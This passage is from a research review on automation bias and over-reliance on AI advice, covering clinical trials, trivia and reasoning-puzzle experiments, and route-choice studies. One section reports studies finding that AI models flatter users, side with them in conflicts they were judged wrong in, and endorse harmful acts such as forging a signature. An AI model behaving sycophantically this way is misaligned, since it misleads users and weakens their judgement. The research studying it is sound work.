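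Other physicians have gained little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, or they may have asked questions that didn't produce them. Either way, a doctor who is vulnerable to bad advice doesn't necessarily accept everything a model produces.

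Both trials used written cases that already included the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from cases like these. In a real consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask and examine, and an early suggestion from the AI could affect which facts the doctor finds.

### Why reliable systems make failures harder to catch

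Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, citing Bailey and Scerbo (2007) on the monitoring of highly reliable systems. Someone who rarely sees a mistake has little reason to expect one and little practice in spotting it. This is a problem for efforts to reduce bias by making systems more accurate.

Better accuracy can still reduce the number of wrong answers people follow. Suppose one system is wrong on 10 of every 100 questions and its users catch six of the errors, while a better system is wrong on two and its users catch neither. Users of the better system have an over-reliance rate of 100%, compared with 40% for users of the first system, but they follow two wrong answers instead of four. The advantage could disappear if their confidence led them to use the system for riskier decisions, where each mistake does more harm.

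Some of the drop in checking may also be reasonable, since a more accurate system needs less checking. Experiments that count only missed failures can't show how much of the drop is reasonable.

### Workload and time pressure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers monitored poorly only when they had other tasks to do, but the pathologists and the prescribing students followed wrong advice even when they had one task at a time.

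Lyell and colleagues expected harder cases to increase the bias. Their simple cases had six pieces of clinical information and three medicines, while the complex ones had 17 pieces and eight medicines. The bias was no greater in the complex cases, and interrupting the students to make them calculate a dose had no effect on it either. However, students without alerts missed about as many unsafe medicines in the simple cases as in the complex ones, so the cases may not have differed enough in difficulty. After an interruption, students could also see from the half-finished prescription on the screen where they had left off. These results are therefore weak evidence that workload doesn't matter in a busy hospital.

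Bailey and Scerbo did find that complexity affected performance in a monitoring task. People performed worse when they watched plain numbers, whose safe limits they had to remember, than when they watched gauges with the danger zones marked. The difference may be due to how hard it is to recognise a fault. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

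Time pressure has mixed effects. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI more weight when they had to hurry, although they still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates. The same paper cites one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. People in a hurry may accept advice because that is quicker than working out the answer themselves, or ignore it because reading it takes time.

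### Uneven protection from experience

Experience partly protected radiologists in a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

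| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms shown with one. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system. The table compares the radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone.

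Among Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists, those with more experience also relied less on the AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found something similar when 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI's help. The physicians benefited overall and resisted the AI's errors, even when a language model supplied a plausible explanation for the wrong answer. But without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

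A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced physicians did. Xu's explanation is that an expert can test the AI's reasons against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat those reasons as part of the evidence. The physicians resisted wrong advice less when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

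Experts don't always recognise a bad explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI cut their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations that came with it did not help them recognise the bias.

However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. In *Automation complacency*, a review of decision support in healthcare, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

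These findings may be compatible if knowledge of a subject and familiarity with a system have different effects. A radiologist who knows what a tumour looks like has grounds to reject a wrong suggestion, whereas a pilot whose alarms have worked for years has learned that no alarm usually means no problem. Professional experience would then protect mainly against commission errors and could increase omission errors. This remains a conjecture because the studies here did not vary the two kinds of experience separately.

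Professionals are also poor at recognizing their own errors. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover trial in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall, but misled clinicians at every level of expertise. Nearly half of the errors they made with AI were associated with its misleading effect. In interviews, all of them denied that it had misled them. If clinicians can't tell when an AI has swayed them, then chatbot users saying they always think answers through is weak evidence that they do.

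### What carries over to a user at home

Two findings should apply to someone asking a chatbot about a rash or a loan. People can follow wrong advice even when they have only one task, and they often fail to consult contrary evidence that is one click away. The prescribing students failed to check it even after being explicitly told to double check, so the short warning beneath a chatbot's reply probably has little effect on its own.

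Everyday users lack professionals' training. Wrong advice with a language model's explanation cut accuracy by 21.1 percentage points among Xu and colleagues' participants without medical backgrounds. Their task was different from the physicians' and simpler, so the difference between the groups' results does not measure the value of medical training.

A doctor may also have to justify a decision to colleagues, a patient or a court, while a person at home usually answers to nobody. But people at home suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, which could make them more careful. These experiments used simulated patients, so participants faced neither kind of pressure.

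People using AI for advice at home get less feedback than professionals do at work. A radiologist uses the same system on many similar images and may later see biopsy results. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute may do so only once and never learn whether there was a better answer. Jovchevski and colleagues note that bias tends to increase when users aren't shown how confident the system is in each case. A chatbot that answers every question in the same assured tone doesn't give users that information.

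Professionals can also have a better idea of how often the system is wrong and how often a given problem turns out to be serious, while a person at home usually knows neither. A hospital can test prescribing software on known cases, and a GP has seen enough headaches to know how few are emergencies.

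## Experiments that change the AI's advice

Researchers study how people without professional training respond to AI advice by randomly assigning them to versions of a system that differ in one feature, such as whether it agrees with the user. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the feature caused it. The researchers usually also set how often the advice is wrong, so these experiments can show how people react to bad advice but not how often they get it in ordinary use.

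### An answer on the screen

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also see an answer from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so the model answered incorrectly almost every time.

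In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. Later experiments paid some groups for accuracy, and the last one displayed the AI's answer automatically.

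| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
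| 3: on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the last three experiments, unpaid participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI groups attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In experiment 3, wrong answers rose from 40% of all questions to 87% with AI. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

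The marking may have exaggerated the loss of accuracy on one question, which asked what vehicle a character drives. The researchers accepted "a car" as correct, but the model wrongly named a Fiat 500, so a participant who copied it lost a mark that a vaguer guess would have earned. The marking can't explain why so few people said "I don't know".

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. They argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. The researchers also tried three newer chatbots, which often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed the question about the vehicle. A participant used to such systems had some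 reason to expect a right answer. If people adopt a chatbot's answer on 80% of questions and it is right on 90% of them, they get at least 72% right, far more than these participants managed alone.

The payments help to test whether people had doubts that they ignored. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. With a chance p of being right, the expected gain from answering is

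10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

which is positive only when p is above one half. In experiment 3, payment reduced requests for the AI's answer from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. The recorded answers were the same in both groups, so the improvement came from the participants' own knowledge or from somewhere else they looked. Some of the unpaid participants could therefore have done better.

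Even with payment, participants with access to AI declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% without it. At the accuracy rates in experiment 3, the average participant lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without it, but would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time.

Advice shown automatically had much the same effect as advice people requested. An AI's answer can therefore change people's willingness to admit ignorance even when they didn't ask for it, which matters now that search engines place AI summaries above their results.

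These experiments are better evidence of over-reliance than of automation bias, because nothing on the screen contradicted the AI. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone checked an answer elsewhere, so the results don't measure complacency directly.

### An adviser that keeps being wrong

A user who discovers a chatbot's mistakes might learn to rely on it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

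The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched.

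The 123 students in experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, which covered a question they had been very unsure about, 95% of students with a helpful adviser switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those with a mixed adviser and 61% of those with an unhelpful one.

People who are unsure may switch answers regardless of the advice, so Jones and colleagues estimated the share who would switch by chance as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. More participants than this, and more than half overall, followed the unhelpful adviser, even though they had just seen it proved wrong four times. When then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, participants gave it only 2.5 out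 of 7.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not learn the correct answers. The switching rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no measurable difference.

In Experiment 3, a harder test, 420 students each discussed a final question that they had originally answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%. Anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The researchers randomly decided who would learn the correct answers along the way, and gave about half the students a one-line hint instead of the conversation.

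| Form of advice | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback protected people from the unhelpful adviser, but it also appears to have made them more likely to be misled by the helpful one when it was wrong. Of the students who had seen the helpful adviser proved right four times, two thirds then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Highly reliable automation in the workplace creates a similar problem.

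Experiment 4 recruited 386 people through an online platform and used either an AI model or another participant as the adviser. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, 90% switched to the AI's answer when it had a helpful record, and 55% did when its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

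Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI starts high and falls when people see it fail. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. A good record may still increase reliance. In a later comparison that better accounted for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth, switching rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after a helpful record. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans' and contained far more mathematics, so its advantage may reflect better arguments as well as greater trust.

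People resisted false arguments better than true ones only when they were already confident. Jones and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments and estimated that someone 50% confident in an answer was about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. For someone 90% confident, true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Chatbot users tend to ask about things they don't know, so this resistance offers them little protection.

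Resisting a false argument did not make people more sceptical of the adviser. Students who received no feedback often kept their own answers in the early conversations when an unhelpful adviser disagreed with them. By the last conversation, they relied on that adviser as much as other students relied on a helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

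In the first three experiments, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking were about four percentage points less likely to switch. Those who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no less likely to switch, although their initial answers were better.

Chatbots are not normally instructed to persuade people of falsehoods, so these switching rates may be higher than unintentional errors would produce. On the other hand, participants were told that the adviser might be wrong and asked to think critically. Feedback is also much scarcer in everyday life than in experiments 1 and 4.

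### Agreement and flattery

In Jones and colleagues' conversations with AI, participants had about two and a half times the odds of switching when the adviser flattered them in its first message. But the researchers did not assign the flattery at random, so it may have followed from something else in the conversation. An experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, gives stronger evidence that such behaviour changes people's judgements.

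Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a conflict and readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current chatbots may agree with users more or less often.

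The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

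| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply also varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint of this research, suggests a mechanism. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If someone complains to a chatbot about a sister without giving the sister's side, a reply that also omits it gives them no reason to reconsider. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Agreement could therefore discourage people from seeking a second opinion, although the researchers did not measure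 this.

The percentages compare sycophantic replies with more critical ones, and no group went without AI. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical replies making people less sure of themselves. The forum's verdict is also a weaker standard than the right answer to a physics question, because the forum's readers heard only one side. The experiments do show that people's view of their own conduct depended on which reply they received.

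People don't always prefer an AI that endorses their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied an adviser's recommendation separately from its reasons. Their 121 participants answered a questionnaire about their values, then compared three AI advisers on eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons that fitted them too. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

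When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that disagreed with them but appealed to their values in 40% of cases, about eight percentage points more often than the one that shared both their opinion and their values. So people may welcome disagreement when the reasons fit their values. This preference could protect them from flattery, but it could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive when its reasons appeal to them. The experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they would have followed the advice.

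Participants were more cautious when they imagined giving an adviser more control. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they only wanted to consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

### Explanations, doubts and sources

An explanation can give users something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer after a conversation with the adviser, compared with 17% after a hint that gave no reasons. The reasons may not explain the whole difference, because a conversation also lets the adviser answer objections.

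The same experiment suggests how explanations might help. In the early conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the adviser switched 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints alone, students were no more likely to switch when the hint was right (25%) than when it was wrong (32%). A false explanation, unlike a bare answer, can contain a step that the user recognises as mistaken.

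Studies of AI explanations often have conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI assistance with data analysis and decisions. In some, evidence against the AI's recommendation made people consider the recommendation for longer, while in others the evidence only added to their mental workload. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view, much as Xu and colleagues found among physicians.

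Stated uncertainty could help users decide which answers to check, provided it tracks the system's errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and adds "I'm not certain" to 30 answers, including 16 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 30 can catch 16 of the 20 errors. If the chatbot added the same words to 30 answers at random, those checks would catch six errors on average. If it added them to all 100, they would not help the user choose which answers to check.

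Research on human advisers suggests that people can use such signals. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants estimated the dates of historical events and received advice that gave a date and a range around it. They learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without seeing the correct dates, possibly because a very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, showed that the adviser knew little. The AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments offered no ranges and could argue fluently for either answer.

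Links to sources can make checking easier, but only if users open them. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a web search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot returns a single decisive answer. Users may not notice what that answer leaves out. In studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people looking up a topic did not ask a conversational system to say more about its sources or explain how it had searched.

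Appeals to authority did not make Jones and colleagues' AI advisers more persuasive. Participants were less likely to switch in conversations where the AI made such appeals, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other tactics in the same conversation. The AI also appealed to authority more often with people who already disagreed with it, so their resistance may have prompted the appeals. An appeal to authority is also different from a link that the user can open and read.

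### Human-like manner

Chatbots write in the first person and often sound friendly, which may lead people to credit them with more understanding than they have. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Language normally comes from people with beliefs and intentions, so fluent text suggests a mind behind it even to someone who knows a computer produced it.

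Cheng and colleagues found no sign in their first experiment that people rely more on a human-like chatbot, although it is plausible that they would. Half the participants read a warm, informal reply and the other half read a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't change the effect of sycophancy. Making a chatbot sound more mechanical is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy on its own.

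In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave everyone AI-written replies but told some participants that a person had written them. This made no significant difference either. But sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. A neutral manner could conceivably make flattery more effective if it makes the AI seem impartial.

The stated source did matter in Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, where only advice labelled as coming from an AI had a significant effect. The players predicted a stranger's behaviour, while Cheng and colleagues' participants judged their own, and people may think AI is better suited to one of these tasks than the other. Both experiments also involved brief encounters, so they can't show how a chatbot's manner affects someone who has confided in it for months.

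### Do paid participants care enough?

Many of these experiments recruited people online and paid them a small fixed sum. These participants gain by finishing quickly, and a wrong answer about a film does them no harm. Perhaps they accept the AI's answer because they have no reason to care, and would check much more carefully if the decision affected their own lives.

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey gives this objection some support. They report that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited workers from Amazon's online platform for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Automation bias was much weaker in three studies of experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. The four studies that found no automation bias also involved experts doing realistic tasks. These counts are approximate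 because the list of nine includes one study twice and the subgroups add up to ten.

The survey can't isolate the effect of motivation. Experts differ from online workers in what they know as well as in how much they care, and the studies that found automation bias were more likely to involve predicting uncertain future events. Ziadeh and Knoche also give no effect sizes. Medical experiments, such as the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, clearly show bias among experts on realistic tasks.

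Marcoccia and colleagues' paid groups offer a more direct test, because participants were randomly assigned to have money at stake or not. In experiment 3, access to AI reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points without payment and by 11 with it. In experiment 4, the loss was 20 points without payment and 13 with it. Payment removed only about a third of the loss in these two experiments, and even less in experiment 2. If the objection were right, payment should have removed most of the loss.

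Paying people made them somewhat more willing to answer "I don't know", but by a similar amount with and without AI, so the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. Shaw and Nave also found that incentives did not eliminate the tendency to adopt an AI's wrong answers.

Indifference doesn't explain Jones and colleagues' results well, even though they did not pay participants for accuracy. Participants who only wanted to finish could have copied a one-line hint even more easily than the conclusion of a conversation, yet far fewer copied the hint. Feedback also sharply reduced reliance on the unhelpful adviser, although no money was at stake. The students in the first three experiments relied heavily on the AI, and so did people recruited online.

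People have a different kind of stake in advice about their own problems. Sycophancy had its smallest effect in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, where participants discussed their own real conflicts in a live chat, though it still made them feel 25% more in the right. Personal involvement may have partly protected them, but the comparison is uncertain because the experiment also differed from the first two in other ways.

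An experiment with a ten-cent penalty can't show how carefully people would check advice about a drug dose. They might check much more when the stakes are higher. But people outside the laboratory don't always have strong reasons to check either. Someone asking a chatbot to compare phone contracts may be nearly as keen to finish as a paid participant, even though they would have to pay for any mistake.

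## Experiments that test users and systems together

Most of the experiments described so far measured how a feature such as flattery affects people on average. To find out whether it affects some people more than others, researchers have to study the user and the system in the same experiment. Several have done so, usually by varying a feature of the advice and giving participants a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI.

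### Interaction effects and sample size

Suppose 400 people each receive one piece of wrong advice from a chatbot. Half see it in tentative wording and half in confident wording, and each half contains equal numbers of sceptical and trusting users. The table gives invented figures for the share who follow the advice.

| | Tentative wording | Confident wording | Effect of confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
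| Sceptical users | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Trusting users | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| All users | 35% | 55% | +20 points |

Confident wording raises the share by 25 percentage points among trusting users and 15 points among the others. The average, 20 points, is the main effect of wording, and the difference, 10 points, is the interaction effect. Without the interaction, confident wording would raise the share among trusting users from 40% to 55% rather than 65%.

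An average can hide an interaction. If confident wording made trusting users 10 percentage points more likely to follow the advice and sceptical users 10 points less likely, its average effect would be zero. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that wording doesn't matter.

Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects, because each part of the comparison rests on fewer people. With n people divided equally among the four groups, and σ for the standard deviation of their individual results, the standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) are

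main effect: 2σ ÷ √n

interaction: 4σ ÷ √n

For a yes-or-no choice, σ is about 50 points, so with 400 people the standard error is 5 points for the main effect and 10 for the interaction. The main effect of 20 points is four standard errors from zero, so the experiment would almost certainly detect it. The interaction of 10 points is only one standard error from zero, so it would be hard to tell from chance. For the interaction to be four standard errors from zero, its standard error would have to fall to 2.5 points. That would take 16 times as many people, or 6,400, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

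Researchers can use fewer participants if they ask each person many questions or show everyone both versions of the advice. Otherwise, failing to find an interaction in a small experiment is weak evidence that none exists. If researchers do find one, they have probably overestimated its size, because only an unusually large estimate would be distinguishable from chance variation.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable assistant

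Shaw and Nave ran three experiments to test their idea of cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little or no thought. Including a small additional online sample, they collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 participants. Everyone tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a coat and a scarf cost £110 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Many people first think the scarf costs £10, but it costs £5.

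Participants with access to AI could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked without it.

| Experiment 1 | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
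| Consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its advice after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The bottom row includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If they were as accurate on those puzzles as the people without AI, then wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That effect is large, but much smaller than the 79.8% figure, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Someone who would have said £10 without help still counts as following the AI.

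Across right and wrong advice combined, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. The difference in confidence was much larger, at 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

#### A time limit

The second experiment gave 485 people access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle. About half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had as long as they wanted. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without AI, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with AI.

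A time limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. In a pooled analysis of all the experiments, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure increased surrender, but they measured it relative to cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and reached the right one. Under time pressure, those cases fell to 6.2% of consultations in which the AI was wrong, while cases in which people rejected the AI's answer but still answered incorrectly rose to 13.8%. Some people may have doubted the AI but lacked the time to work out a better answer.

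Good advice was particularly useful under time pressure. Even with the time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right and 12.1% of those it got wrong. These participants chose to use the chatbot, so they may also have differed from the others in ability.

#### Payment and feedback

The third experiment had 450 online participants. For each correct answer, about half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. This group also learned immediately whether each answer was right.

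| Experiment 3 | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved it when the AI gave the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved it when the AI gave the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback led people to accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice. A general suspicion of the AI would have led them to accept less of both. Shaw and Nave assigned both the circumstances and the quality of the advice at random, so this is good causal evidence that the two interact.

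Wrong advice still lowered accuracy compared with working alone, by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group. The difference could be due to chance, or people who tried harder may have had more right answers to lose.

The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Feedback may account for much of the combined effect, because in the experiments described earlier it greatly reduced reliance on a bad adviser, while payment alone recovered only part of the accuracy lost to AI.

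Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all these cases as surrender, although some people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The puzzles are also unusual because anyone can check the advice with a little arithmetic. They test whether people are willing to think, but reveal little about what people do when the evidence is in a document they don't have.

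### Trust, effortful thinking and reasoning ability

After the puzzles, participants completed questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

Trust had the most consistent association with following the AI. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about three and a half times the odds of following wrong advice. They also consulted the chatbot more often. People with higher fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice in that experiment.

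People with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thought, consulted the chatbot less and solved more puzzles when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, however, they were not reliably less likely to adopt its answer. The trait may protect people partly by leading them to try the puzzle themselves. In the pooled analysis, they were also more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one, so their advantage did not come only from asking less often.

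These findings are all correlations. Shaw and Nave assigned the advice at random but could not assign people's dispositions, so trusting users may differ from sceptical ones in ways the researchers did not measure. They also asked about trust after the task, so people who had relied on the chatbot and felt that it helped may have reported more trust. Using a chatbot for a few minutes is less likely to have changed anyone's score on the intelligence test.

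The second experiment also directly tested whether a circumstance, time pressure, changed the role of these dispositions. It did not significantly change the role of any of them, and trust predicted following the AI about as strongly with the time limit as without it. The estimates are precise enough to make a very large interaction unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one.

### Route advice with and without explanations

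A user's attitude to AI can matter with one version of a system but not with another. Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024), in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, asked 90 volunteers to choose the faster of two routes on each of 19 road maps. A system the volunteers believed was an AI always recommended leaving the initial route because of a disruption. It was right on 15 maps. On the other four, the disruption was not on the initial route, and volunteers could see this if they looked closely at the map.

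A randomly chosen group also read a short explanation with each recommendation, for example that there had been an accident and the new route would avoid a traffic jam. The typical participant in this group followed two of the four wrong recommendations, compared with one of the four for the typical participant who read no explanations. Harbarth and colleagues had expected the explanations to help people notice mistakes. Explanations did not make people more willing to follow correct recommendations.

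The explanations described the disruption but left out the fact that mattered, its exact location. Harbarth and colleagues suggest that the details may have drawn attention away from the map, or that people accept advice more readily when it comes with any plausible reason. They did not measure attention, so they can't tell which is right.

After the task, participants rated how useful the AI was, and the researchers used this rating to measure how well participants expected it to perform. Over the whole sample, the rating did not predict how often people followed wrong recommendations. Among participants who had read explanations, those who rated the AI as more useful followed more of its wrong recommendations, but there was no such relationship among those who had not. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted.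 Perhaps people without explanations had to study the map whatever they thought of the AI, while explanations gave people who thought highly of it a reason to stop studying the map.

This is an interaction between a disposition and a system feature, but 90 people is a small sample for detecting one. Harbarth and colleagues planned their sample to detect moderate to large main effects. They later calculated that it had a 99.8% chance of detecting the interaction, assuming a large effect. As in the puzzle experiments, people rated the AI's usefulness after the task, so they may have judged it useful because they had followed it. The main effect of explanations is more secure than the interaction because the explained and unexplained versions were assigned at random.

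### Questionnaires about complacency

Participants in the route experiment also rated their own complacency. Those who had read explanations rated themselves as less inclined towards complacency (3.17 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.46), although they followed more wrong recommendations. When asked whether they had trusted the AI blindly, 87.8% of all participants said no.

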